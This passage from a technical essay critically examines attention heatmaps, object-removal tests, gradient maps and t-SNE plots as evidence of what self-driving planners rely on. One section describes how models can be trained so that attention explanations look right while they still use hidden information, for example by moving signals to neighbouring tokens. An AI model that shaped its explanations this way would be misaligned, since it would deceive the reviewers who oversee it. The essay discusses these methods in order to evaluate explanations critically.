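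Gupta and colleagues applied removal to LAV, a planner that uses laser scans, by deleting the points inside an object's box. Removal's low score doesn't prove that it measures influence badly, because LAV may have ignored many of the cars that people watch. In one failure they describe, deleting a truck made LAV plan to slow down. They treat this as a mistake in estimating importance, which it is by the annotators' standard, but it also shows that LAV responded to the deletion in a way no driver would.

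Their own method did best, at 0.710. It combines removal with imagined changes in motion, such as a vehicle braking hard, speeding up or changing lane, and checks whether a collision would follow. These changes capture what a vehicle might do next, which the annotators also considered.

Human labels also depend on the instructions. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people per scene to mark every agent that influenced a self-driving vehicle in recorded traffic. They told the labellers to include an agent when unsure, and counted an agent as causal if any labeller chose it. Of these agents, 24% were chosen by only one labeller. The labellers also did not have to trace indirect influence, so in a queue of five cars they only had to mark the one directly in front. Such labels can help an engineer judge whether a planner responds to the agents it should, but not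 whether an attention map matches the planner's computation.

### Removing each object from PlanT 2.0's input

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention with the planner's own output. They generated more than 80,000 scenes in two of CARLA's towns, with PlanT 2.0 driving the ego vehicle and a traffic simulator moving the others. In each scene, they deleted one object at a time from the planner's input and recorded the new plan. They then calculated each object's relevance:

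$$R_o = \max\left(\frac{\Delta v_o}{2.0\ \text{m/s}},\ \frac{\text{ADE}_o}{1.5\ \text{m}}\right)$$

Here Δ*v* is the change in planned speed when object *o* disappears, and ADE, the average displacement error, is the average distance between corresponding points of the paths planned with and without *o*. An object counts as relevant if *R* is greater than 1. A slow car that reduces the planned speed by 5 metres per second has a relevance of at least 2.5. A car that makes the ego vehicle change lane can count as relevant even if the planned speed stays the same.

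The two divisors are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's plan depends slightly on the order of the objects in its input, although that order has no significance on the road. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez reordered the objects many times and set each floor at the 99th percentile of the resulting changes. Reordering alone changed the planned speed by more than 2 metres per second, or about 7 km/h, in one case in a hundred.

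To get a similar yes-or-no answer from attention scores, they ranked the objects by score and looked for a sharp drop. Starting at the top, they divided each object's score by the next one's until the ratio exceeded a threshold, β. They counted the object just before the drop, and all those above it, as relevant according to attention. Suppose four cars have scores of 10, 9.5, 6 and 5.8. If β is 1.1, the top two cars count, because 9.5 divided by 6 is the first ratio above the threshold. If β is 2.0, no car counts because no ratio is large enough.

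The last-layer, sum and rollout scores described earlier each showed a trade-off between recall, the share of relevant objects that attention flags, and precision, the share of flagged objects that are relevant. The table gives the results for the sum score. Recall was measured in scenes with one or two relevant objects, and precision in scenes where attention flagged one or two objects.

| Measure | Single-lane straight | Multi-lane straight | Single-lane junction | Multi-lane junction |
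|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant (β = 1.1) | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant (β = 1.1) | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
| Precision, one flagged (β = 2.0) | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two flagged (β = 2.0) | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On single-lane straights, attention flagged the relevant object almost every time. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez attribute this to the planner's tendency to attend to whatever is directly ahead, which it may have learned from the expert, whose speed depends on the gap to the vehicle in front. But when attention flagged a single object on these roads, that object was relevant in only 27.9% of cases. The same tendency would explain this low precision, since the car ahead often has no effect on the plan.

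Two pictured scenes illustrate the misses. The first is the junction with the leaving car and the crossing car. In the second, slower vehicles block both lanes of a two-lane road, so the ego vehicle has to slow down. Deleting either one changed the plan substantially, but attention flagged only the one in the ego vehicle's lane.

### What the percentages measure

The recall and precision figures come from different thresholds, each chosen because it gave the sum score its best result on that measure, so no single threshold gives both figures. Precision would be lower than the table suggests at the threshold that gives 98.3% recall, and recall would drop if the threshold were set for precision instead.

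The recall of about 48% in scenes with two relevant objects may be due more to the cutoff than to the ranking. With β at 1.1, the rule stops flagging objects as soon as one has over 10% more attention than the next. If it stops after the first object, recall can't exceed 50% in a scene with two relevant ones. If it flagged exactly one object in every such scene, an average recall of 47.6 to 48.6% would mean that this object was relevant 95 to 97% of the time. Even so, a reader who looks only at the brightest car on a map will miss the other relevant object.

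Unlike recall, precision includes scenes with no relevant object whenever attention flags something in them. Suppose attention flags one car in each of 100 scenes, and only 40 of the scenes contain a car that changes the plan. Precision would then be at most 40%, even if attention ranked the cars perfectly. Because attention weights are relative, the rule can flag an irrelevant car merely because it gets twice the attention of another irrelevant car. Attention maps have the same weakness in ordinary use, so the low precision is a fair warning to people who read them, but it doesn't show how often attention ranks an irrelevant car above a relevant one.

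A simple baseline would have helped here too, such as a rule that always flags the vehicle directly ahead. If that rule matched attention's 98% recall on single-lane straights, attention would add nothing on those roads.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez also compared how sharply relevance scores and attention separate relevant from irrelevant objects, using only scenes in which all three attention scores had found every relevant object. They divided each relevant object's score by the average score of the irrelevant ones. At the 95th percentile, this ratio was about ten times as large for relevance as for attention. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, because deleting an object that has no effect gives a relevance near zero, whereas softmax gives every object some attention. Shading cars by attention therefore makes irrelevant ones look more important than they are.

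### Faults in the removal test

Removal can fail when either of two vehicles would be enough to stop the ego vehicle. Suppose two cars have stopped one behind the other in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner chooses these speeds:

| Cars in the input | Planned speed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 m/s |
| Nearer car only | 1 m/s |
| Farther car only | 2.5 m/s |
| Both | 1 m/s |

Deleting the nearer car changes the speed by 1.5 metres per second, which gives a relevance of 0.75. Deleting the farther car changes nothing. Neither car counts as relevant, although together they slow the ego vehicle by 9 metres per second. If attention flags the nearer car, the study records a false alarm, and the scene drops out of the recall figures.

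This may partly explain why no single-lane straight in the study had two relevant objects. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez consider this result intuitive, since only the car directly ahead should matter there. But a test that deletes one car at a time would tend to produce the same result even if the planner also took account of the car beyond that one.

Roelofs and colleagues had already described this problem with two pedestrians blocking a car's path, and Lusvarghi and colleagues with two cars that prevent a left turn. Lusvarghi and colleagues proposed adding each object to an empty scene instead. For the two stopped cars, this gives changes of 9 and 7.5 metres per second, so both count.

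Adding objects one at a time has the opposite fault. On the road with a slow vehicle in each lane, the one in the neighbouring lane matters only because the ego vehicle would otherwise use that lane to overtake. Deleting it reveals this effect, but adding it alone to an empty road would probably change nothing. Removal works best for vehicles that are each necessary for the braking, and addition for vehicles that are each sufficient.

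Shapley values are a compromise between the two. They average an agent's effect over every order in which the agents could be added to the scene. The nearer stopped car gets 5.25 metres per second and the farther one 3.75, which add up to the full 9. Shapley values take more computation, because ten agents can form 1,024 combinations, whereas removing them one at a time takes only ten extra runs.

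Researchers have applied related methods to trajectory prediction models, which forecast how road users will move, but to measure how much each agent contributes to the accuracy of a prediction, not how much it changes the plan. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) found that existing models trained on popular datasets did not rely on interactions between road users, although their developers claimed they did. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) found that some surrounding agents improve a prediction and others worsen it, and that the two effects almost cancel out.

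Redundant agents may be common in dense traffic. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) simulated crowds and found that removing certain neighbours one at a time had almost no effect on the ego agent. Removing more than two of them together often changed its behaviour.

A second objection is that deleting agents creates scenes unlike those in the training data. When Roelofs and colleagues deleted every agent that their labellers considered irrelevant, the error of several trajectory prediction models changed by 25 to 38%. They suggest that sparse scenes may have been rare in training, and that the models may have used other vehicles to infer where the road was. Averaged over the models, the error changed by 0.131 metres when they deleted all irrelevant agents, but by only 0.051 metres when they deleted only as many irrelevant agents as there were relevant ones.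 Deleting a single object, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did, should therefore distort a scene much less, though it can still leave an odd one, such as a queue of cars with nothing blocking them.

Deleting an object from a snapshot also leaves its effects on other road users in place. Rahimi and colleagues describe an elderly pedestrian who makes another pedestrian change course, which forces the ego agent to slow down. Removing the first pedestrian from their simulation lets the second walk straight on, but deleting the first from a snapshot leaves the second in the same place with the same heading. The test on PlanT 2.0 therefore measures each object's direct effect on one plan, which is the right measure for judging an attention map but not for predicting how traffic would have moved without the object.

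The noise floors also cause errors. A car that makes the ego vehicle slow down by 1.5 metres per second without changing its path is irrelevant by definition, although a passenger would notice the braking. Lowering the floors would catch more real effects but let in more ordering noise, some of which already gets through by construction. Averaging the plan over many random orders of the objects, with and without the car, would make smaller effects easier to detect. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses another scale for models that work from camera images. It edits an object out of the images and divides the resulting change in trajectory by the change caused by blanking the camera. This makes models easier to compare, but the ratio alone doesn't show whether an effect exceeds the noise.

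Even a perfect removal test would measure only what the planner uses. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the SparseDrive audit mentioned earlier, compared removal effects with a separate estimate of whether each agent could physically affect the ego vehicle. On average, agents that could affect the vehicle influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as those that couldn't. But in individual frames, the most influential agent that couldn't affect the vehicle changed the plan as much as one that could.

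### Conclusions that hold up

The objections weaken the precision figures most. Redundant cars, high noise floors and scenes with nothing relevant can all cause a reasonable highlight to be counted as a false alarm. On single-lane straights, the true share of highlighted cars that affect PlanT 2.0's plan could be well above 28%, but finding out how far above would require repeating the test with pairs of cars and lower noise floors. The leaving car at the junction still proves that a car can get the most attention without changing the plan.

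In junction scenes with exactly one relevant object, attention missed that object about 15% of the time. Redundancy can't explain these misses, because deleting the object changed the plan by more than 2 metres per second or 1.5 metres. Some could be ordering noise that passed the floors, but the crossing car is a convincing example of a real miss. A car that is dark on an attention map may therefore still have affected the plan.

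The high recall on single-lane straights also holds up, but it is weak support for attention maps. These scenes have one relevant vehicle, usually straight ahead, so they are where a reader least needs an attention map to find it.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude that attention is a correlational measure of relevance, not a causal one. Their data support the narrower claim that three ways of combining PlanT 2.0's attention weights, used with one cutoff rule, do not reliably predict what happens when an object is removed. Other combinations, such as ones that include value vectors, might do better. The result also comes from a single planner in simulation. The audit of SparseDrive extends the removal test to recorded traffic but does not compare influence with attention.

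None of this contradicts the 96.82 Renz and colleagues reported. Attention in the original PlanT may well have peaked on the vehicle the expert needed to avoid, even if many of its peaks in quieter moments fell on vehicles that changed nothing. Deleting vehicles from the original PlanT's input, singly and in pairs, would show whether the vehicle that was enough for the expert also changed PlanT's waypoints.

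## Attention heatmaps over camera images

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez could delete a single car from PlanT 2.0's input because each car had its own token. A camera-based planner has only image patches, and papers usually show its attention as a heatmap. The warmest colours mark the patches with the most attention. Heatmaps are harder to test than lists of cars because a tester must decide which patches belong together and what to replace them with.

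### Attention blobs and a masking test

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained a network to steer from a single front camera, using about 16 hours of recorded driving, mostly on highways in clear daylight. Its design is older than that of the transformer planners. Convolutional layers reduce each 80-by-160-pixel image to a 10-by-20 grid of cells, with 64 numbers per cell. A recurrent network then computes one attention weight per cell, and a softmax makes the 200 weights add up to 1. The network multiplies each cell's numbers by that cell's weight and computes the steering from the results.

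Kim and Canny turned the weights into a heatmap and tested it as follows:

1. They enlarge the grid eightfold to the size of the image and smooth it with a Gaussian filter, which blends each point with its surroundings.
2. They scatter 500 random points over the map, more densely where attention is higher.
3. A clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together in space and time into "blobs" and discards isolated points.
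4. They draw an outline around each blob, set every pixel inside it to zero and run the network again.
5. They keep the blob on the map if masking it affects the prediction, and remove it otherwise.

Spurious blobs made up 62% of all blobs on a public dataset from the company Comma.ai and 58% on a dataset from a Hyundai research centre. Most hot spots on the unfiltered maps therefore marked regions that the network did not need.

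In Kim and Canny's account, attention has to pass on everything that might matter, such as trees and bushes in places where road signs often stand, and later layers filter out what doesn't. They therefore don't regard attention to such objects as a fault in the network. A hot spot on a bush would mean that information about the bush had reached the later layers, not that it had affected the steering.

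The percentages depend on the masking test, which can err in both directions. If the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car in its lane, masking either one changes little, and both count as spurious. The same redundancy problem affected the deletion tests on PlanT 2.0. A black polygon on the road is also an unusual input for the network and might change the steering regardless of what it covers. The paper gives no threshold for how large an effect must be to count. Its introduction describes masking as setting attention weights to zero, but its method section sets pixels to zero. Zeroing the weights would block only the information that passes through those cells, whereas blackening pixels also changes the features of neighbouring cells and the attention computed from them.

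### From weights to colours

A transformer planner produces far more attention weights than Kim and Canny's network, so drawing its heatmap takes more decisions, each of which can create or hide a hot spot.

The first decision is which layer to show. *MOJITO* presents maps from several of its planner's 12 blocks. Attention falls on the drivable area ahead in the first block, moves to large objects and obstacles on both sides of the road in the middle blocks, and covers both the drivable area and roadside obstacles in the last blocks. A paper that printed only the first map or only a middle one would suggest that the planner attends to just the road or just obstacles, depending on the map chosen.

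Averaging attention weights can hide a strong signal from only a few tokens or heads. Suppose a planner has eight waypoint tokens, and only the token for the first waypoint attends to a cyclist, with a weight of 0.4. The average over the eight tokens is 0.05. A patch of road that receives 0.06 from every token will look warmer than the cyclist, although no waypoint depends on that patch as heavily as the first waypoint depends on the cyclist. If only one of eight heads attends to the cyclist, averaging over heads divides the weight by eight again.

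A heatmap also leaves out every token that is not part of the image. In MOJITO's planner, the waypoint tokens distribute their attention over image patches, up to 512 tokens from a laser scanner, and one another. If the image patches received 10% of the attention in one scene and 90% in another, the two heatmaps could look identical once the colours were rescaled. The problem is small for VLG-Drive, the three-camera planner described earlier, where Zhang and colleagues report that 99.94% of the planning tokens' attention falls on the image grid.

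Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph makes the heatmap look more detailed than the weights are. One of VLG-Drive's cells covers 64 by 64 pixels of a camera image, so a distant pedestrian can occupy a small part of a cell. Smoothing can even move a hot spot. If three neighbouring cells have weights of 0.09, 0 and 0.09, surrounded by zeros, and smoothing replaces each weight with the average of itself and its left and right neighbours, the three weights become 0.03, 0.06 and 0.03, and the middle cell, which received no attention, becomes the hottest.

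Heatmap colours are usually scaled separately for each image. On a grid of 1,530 cells, the average weight is about 0.00065. In one scene the weights might range only from 0.0006 to 0.0007, and in another a single cell might receive 0.2. If the software maps each image's lowest and highest weights to the ends of the colour scale, both scenes will have a bright red spot, though attention in the first is almost uniform. Using the same colour scale for all scenes would prevent this.

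Making low-attention regions transparent can make attention look more concentrated than it is. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this on a grid of 3,936 patches. Suppose 100 patches each receive 0.002 of the total attention and pass the cutoff, while the others each receive about 0.0002 and do not. The overlay would show a few distinct spots on an otherwise unmarked photograph, but those spots would hold only 20% of the attention.

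### Claims about planners from 2026

*MOJITO* concludes from its maps that the planner "dynamically adapts its visual attention to the driving context", and that this contributes to more stable and precise planning. But the differences it describes are between blocks, and attention maps differ between blocks in any transformer. If attention adapted to the context, maps from the same block would differ between scenes or route commands. Showing that this contributes to planning would require an intervention, such as masking the highlighted obstacles, and the paper doesn't report one.

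This planner's later maps are especially hard to interpret because the waypoint tokens and the image patches attend to each other. When *MOJITO* blocked attention from the sensor tokens to the waypoints, the planner's score fell from 88.9 to 85.7 on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. The score, out of 100, combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The drop suggests that the planner uses the information that sensor tokens take from the waypoints. By a late block, a patch that shows a parked van may also carry information about the provisional plan, and a waypoint token that attends to the patch may be retrieving that information rather than information about the van.

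Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a map that is less directly connected to the plan. Their system compresses each camera frame into 16 vectors, called registers, and uses them to plan. The heatmap shows the registers' attention to image patches in the last block of the image encoder, averaged over all heads and registers. In the four scenes shown, the warm areas include traffic lights, vehicles ahead, a cyclist and road markings, while a large wall, a billboard and the sky remain mostly clear. According to the paper, this pattern explains why 16 vectors per frame are enough for planning.

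At best, the map shows where the registers collect information. It doesn't show which registers the planner then uses most. If only two of the 16 registers affected the braking, the other 14 would still make up most of the averaged map.

Yang and colleagues also ran a test that involves changing the scene. They used an image generator to remove the car ahead in 400 photographs and insert a pedestrian in another 400. They also turned 400 scenes into night and 400 into heavy rain. Two annotators checked every edited image, and 1.82% of the first attempts failed and had to be replaced. For each pair, the team measured how far the encoder's output moved, relative to its original length:

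| Representation | Object edits | Night and rain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 registers | 0.736 | 0.520 | 1.41 |
| DINOv2, the encoder they started from | 0.297 | 0.692 | 0.43 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, another image encoder | 0.189 | 0.551 | 0.34 |

This test gives much better evidence than the heatmaps do that training made the registers more sensitive to road users. Night and rain still moved the registers by about half their length, so they don't ignore the background entirely. But the test measures only the registers, and a large change in them may not slow the vehicle down. In the planner WA-JEPA, for example, a new route command changed the internal state but hardly turned the path. Running the complete planner on the same pairs and recording its waypoints would show whether the plan changes too.

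In *AUGUstus*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare the attention of two versions of a planner built on a vision-language model. During training, one version also writes a short text giving each important road user's position in the image and roughly where it will be next. The other learns only to plan. In one pictured scene, the version trained with text places 46% of its attention inside the box around a nearby vehicle that poses a risk, and the other version places 0% there. Ye, Jiang and colleagues write that the second version "misses" the vehicle. However, the maps show only the last layer with full attention and the most recent of four video frames, so information about the vehicle could also have reached the plan through earlier layers or frames.

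Training with text raised the NAVSIM score from 89.2 to 90.6. Ye and colleagues consider the attention maps consistent with this improvement, particularly in avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The share of scenes without an at-fault collision rose from 98.8% to 99.0%, and the share in which the vehicle stayed on the drivable area rose from 96.8% to 97.9%. These gains fit that explanation only partly. More attention to risky vehicles would most directly explain fewer collisions, but staying on the road improved more. It is still unclear whether the training helped by redirecting attention.

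### Neater maps and better driving

If a focused heatmap were a sign of good planning, changing the focus should change the quality of the driving. Kim and Canny have some evidence on this. They trained versions of their network with a penalty that encourages attention to cover more of the image over time. As they raised the penalty coefficient from 0 to 10 and 20, the maps spread visibly. The average steering error in degrees hardly changed:

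| Dataset | No penalty | Coefficient 10 | Coefficient 20 | Similar network without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.44 | 2.54 |
| Hyundai centre | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.27 |
| Udacity | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.19 | 4.12 |

The widest maps came with the lowest error on one dataset and the highest error among the attention models on another. All of these differences are small compared with the variation between frames, which had standard deviations of 1.6 to 5.0 degrees. On these data, the width of the map is therefore almost useless for predicting how accurately the network steers. However, the comparison only measures agreement with a human driver on recorded frames, without letting the network drive, and the average might not reveal rare but dangerous errors.

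Kim and Canny's filter makes the attention map neater by removing spurious blobs. The filter runs after the network has computed its steering, so it does not change the driving.

One of the models Ye and colleagues tested would make a useful control. It was trained on text abbreviated to about 14 symbols per scene and scored 89.1 on NAVSIM, below the 89.2 of the version without text. If this model also concentrated its attention on risky vehicles, that focus could not be what improved the planning. Their explanation would be better supported if its attention resembled that of the version without text.

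### Replacing the cells that get the most attention

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the warm parts of VLG-Drive's attention heatmap affect its plan. The planner's eight planning tokens attend to the 1,530 image cells in three successive layers. The team recovered the attention weights for all layers, heads and planning tokens. They then replaced selected cells in every layer with the average cell from the same camera and recomputed the trajectory. They measured the effect as the average distance between the original and new waypoints.

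| Cells replaced | Average shift of the waypoints |
|---|---|
| The 5% with the most attention | 0.717 m |
| Random cells, same number | 0.066 m |
| The 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 m |
| Cells along the vehicle's path | 0.414 m |
| Random cells, as many as along the path | 0.043 m |

The path region consists of the cells within one cell of the recorded trajectory, projected onto the camera images. Zhang and colleagues used this trajectory only to choose the cells and did not give it to the planner.

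The test covers 12 of the 3,373 scenes in the validation set. For each of four commands (left, straight, right and unknown), the team chose one scene with low planner error, one with medium error and one with high error. This ensures some variety but leaves only three scenes per command. The differences in attention between cameras under left and right commands come from this small sample, as does the finding that the front camera received 59.5% of the attention under a straight command.

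The results support the claim that VLG-Drive relies on the cells it attends to most. Replacing them moved the plan about 11 times as far as replacing random cells. Zhang and colleagues report only averages, so a few scenes could account for much of the difference. In the most extreme case, a shift of 8.6 metres in one scene and none in the other 11 would produce the reported average of 0.717 metres. Individual results for the 12 scenes would show how consistent the effect is.

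In VLG-Drive's planning layers, the image cells do not exchange information with one another, so a cell that gets almost no weight from the planning tokens has almost no way to affect the plan. This helps explain why the cells with the least attention have such a tiny effect. In PlanT 2.0, by contrast, a car that gets little direct attention can pass information through another car's token. The close match between attention and effect in VLG-Drive may therefore not hold for planners whose scene tokens keep exchanging information.

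Zhang and colleagues conclude that the predictions depend on a small set of cells "concentrated along the driving path". Their results support the importance of the path but not quite this description. The path region covers only 2.19% of the grid, so more than half of the top 5% of cells must lie outside it, as did about 87% of the attention on the grid.

The random cells are a weak comparison for the path, since many of them probably show sky, buildings or the far side of the road. A connected strip of the neighbouring lane, with the same number of cells, would be a stricter control. If replacing that strip had much less effect than replacing the path, this would indicate that the planner depends on its own path, not just on the road.

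The test also does not identify an agent. A car directly ahead is in the path region, so the replacement removes both the car and the road beneath it. Each cell also contains information from outside its own part of the photograph. Half of its content comes from the last layer of a vision-language model, which has already combined information from other patches, the route command and the vehicle's recent motion. A cell on the road may therefore contain information about a cyclist at the kerb. To find out whether the cyclist matters, an engineer would have to edit the cyclist out of the camera images before the model processes them.

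The test doesn't show which rule the planner follows either. It measures how far the waypoints move but not in which direction, so a shift of 0.717 metres could mean that the vehicle brakes later, speeds up or swerves. A planner that stops for pedestrians and one that stops for anything tall on a crossing could also produce the same number.

These findings are compatible with Kim and Canny's result that a large share of blobs were spurious, because Zhang and colleagues replaced all the top cells at once, whereas Kim and Canny masked each blob separately. A group of cells can have a large effect on the plan even if most of the hot spots in it have none. Kim and Canny tested the kind of claim a reader makes by pointing to one hot spot on a heatmap, and it held for about 40% of the blobs.

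### Gradient and perturbation maps

Some heatmaps use gradients instead of attention weights. A gradient map shows how sensitive one chosen output, such as the planned speed, is to a tiny change in each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all these values. Unlike an attention map, a gradient map reflects the whole computation, including the value vectors and residual connections, and it can differ between speed and steering.

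Its weakness is that it describes only tiny changes. Suppose the planned speed in metres per second is

$$v = \max(0,\ 10 - 2e)$$

where *e* is the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian. If *e* is 8, the planner stops. A slightly larger or smaller *e* makes no difference, so the gradient is zero and the pedestrian stays dark on the map. Yet without the pedestrian, the vehicle would drive at 10 metres per second.

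A method called integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient as the input changes from a neutral one to the real one. Here the gradient is -2 while *e* rises from 0 to 5, and 0 from there to 8. The average is -1.25, and multiplying it by the total change in *e* of 8 gives -10, the full effect of the pedestrian. But the result depends on the neutral input, and nobody knows what a neutral traffic scene looks like. A black image is a common choice, but it looks more like night than an empty road.

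A perturbation map measures the effect of larger changes to the image. The tester covers one region at a time, runs the planner again and colours the region by how far the plan moves. Kim and Canny used a version of this that masks only regions that already have attention. They preferred regions to single pixels because methods that trace the output back to pixels don't formally measure how larger features affect the output.

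Perturbation comes closest to the definition of influence, but it is slow. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.123 seconds per plan for VLG-Drive on one graphics card. Covering its 1,530 image regions one at a time would take almost half an hour per scene if each run started from the images. The result also depends on the size of the covered region. Covering a small part of a lorry may change nothing because the rest is still visible. A cover large enough for the whole lorry may also hide a cyclist. Realistic edits like those of Yang and colleagues avoid black rectangles and can target one object, but someone has to check that the image generator changed nothing else.

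### Maps from networks with random weights

A heatmap can look convincing regardless of what the network has learned, because the photograph has an obvious subject. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, working from the output back to the input, and drew the maps again. If a map explains what the network learned, it should change when the trained weights are replaced.

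Plain gradient maps did change, and so did those from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, still showed the objects' outlines, much like the output of an edge detector, which has learned nothing about objects. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and again found that some methods gave maps much like those of a properly trained network.

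Two later papers dispute how much a failed test proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the results. If the object is the only prominent thing in the image, maps from trained and untrained networks may overlap for that reason alone. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so features that were strong before tend to stay strong. Even a faithful map should therefore change only to a limited extent. They also found that the measures used to compare maps can favour methods that produce noisy maps.

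Passing the randomised test is therefore a modest requirement, and failing it is a reason to investigate further. The test would still be informative for camera-based planners, because they often build on image encoders that were trained to recognise objects before any training on driving data. SparseWAM, for example, freezes its encoder's original weights and trains only the registers and small additions to the encoder. If registers without driving training also highlighted cars and traffic lights, the heatmap would reflect the encoder more than the planning. But the test cannot establish influence, because a trained planner's map can differ completely from a random planner's and still highlight a car that does not affect the plan.

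### Attention trained to look right

Training can also make a heatmap match people's expectations without changing what the model relies on. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with text. In one task, models inferred a person's occupation from a short biography, and gendered words such as "he" and "she" helped. Models trained with a penalty for attention to these words gave them very little attention but remained almost as accurate, because they still used the information. The altered attention maps made study participants less likely to notice that a model relied on gender.

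The models could avoid the penalty in two ways. Networks that mixed information between words could move the gender information to a neighbouring word and attend to that one. The others could lengthen the vectors of the gendered words, so that these still had an effect when multiplied by a tiny attention weight. Both methods are also possible in transformer planners.

A heatmap can also highlight pedestrians who have no effect on the planner's speed. Suppose engineers reward a planner for attending to pedestrians. The planner may learn to place large attention weights on pedestrian patches whose value vectors contribute nothing to the speed. The heatmap would then show what a safety reviewer hopes to see, but the planner would drive as before.

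AUGUstus does not reward attention directly, but its training could have a milder version of this effect. The model learns to write text that must state the positions of important road users. While writing, it can draw on the tokens that hold the plan, so errors in the text also train those tokens. They may attend to a risky vehicle because this helps the model describe the vehicle, whether or not it helps the model avoid it. The deployed planner normally skips the text but keeps the attention it learned in training.

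Editing the risky vehicle out of the camera images would help to separate the two explanations. If the plan changed much more in the version trained with text than in the version trained without text, the extra attention would probably reflect extra influence on the plan. If both plans changed equally, the 46% on the heatmap would be a by-product of learning to describe the scene.

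## What a t-SNE plot keeps and what it discards

A t-SNE plot covers thousands of scenes, unlike a heatmap, which shows one. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, in 2008. The method uses only the distances between the scenes' embeddings.

### The algorithm

The algorithm turns the distances between embeddings into probabilities, then searches for positions on the plane that give similar probabilities. For a scene *i* with embedding *x*ᵢ, it gives every other scene *j* a neighbour probability:

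$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the probability depends on squared distances. This is the same softmax as in an attention head, with negative squared distances in place of the scores. For each scene, the probabilities assigned to the other scenes sum to 1, and the nearest scenes get most of that total.

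The width *σ*ᵢ determines how quickly the probability falls with distance, and every scene has its own. The user sets only the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that should count. For each scene, the algorithm adjusts the width until the entropy of the neighbour probabilities, a measure of how evenly they spread, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. For example, a scene that divides its probability equally among eight others has an entropy of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8. The usual default is 30. The algorithm then gives each pair a single probability, which makes the total over all *n* scenes equal to 1:

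$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

On the plane, where scene *i* has position *y*ᵢ, the probability of a pair follows a different curve, taken from Student's t-distribution:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it falls slowly at large distances. If a pair of dots should have one hundredth of the probability of two dots in the same place, the t-curve puts them about 10 units apart, whereas a bell curve of width 1 would put them 3 units apart. For one ten-thousandth, the distances are 100 and 4.3. The heavy tail makes room for moderately dissimilar scenes on a crowded plane, but it also stretches the gaps between groups.

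The algorithm moves the dots to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair with *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.01 adds 0.23 to this sum, while a pair with *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.1 changes it by only -0.023. Separating true neighbours therefore raises the sum substantially. Placing dissimilar points side by side has little direct effect on it, although it leaves less of *q* for other pairs.

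Each step of the search combines an attraction between neighbours with a repulsion between all dots, as *Clustering with t-SNE, Provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) explains. In the opening phase, called early exaggeration, the algorithm multiplies every *p* by a constant, which strengthens the attraction and produces tight clumps that can still move around. The original t-SNE paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and van der Maaten's 2014 version used 12 for 250 steps. The search starts from random positions and can get stuck, so different starts can give different plots. In one of Linderman and Steinerberger's examples, even a simple line of points in three dimensions came out tangled.

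### Neighbours, sizes and gaps

A t-SNE plot is most reliable about near neighbours. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on four datasets of texts, cells and human genomes. t-SNE was the best at keeping each point's ten nearest neighbours, but worse than some older methods at preserving distances overall. No method can keep all neighbours in general. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that keeping neighbours close and non-neighbours far apart typically takes more dimensions as the number of points grows.

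The size of a cluster on the plot is a poor measure of its spread in the data. Suppose two groups have the same number of scenes and lie very far apart, with all distances equal to 1 within the first group and 10 within the second. The widths *σ* are ten times as large in the second group, so the neighbour probabilities are the same in both, and t-SNE's objective does not favour drawing the groups at different sizes.

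The distance between clusters is equally uninformative. Once two groups are so far apart that the probabilities between their points are practically zero, moving them further apart changes nothing. The axes have no meaning either, because rotating the plot leaves every *q* unchanged. De Bodt and colleagues advise authors to remove the tick marks. Even so, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters on plots that do not preserve them.

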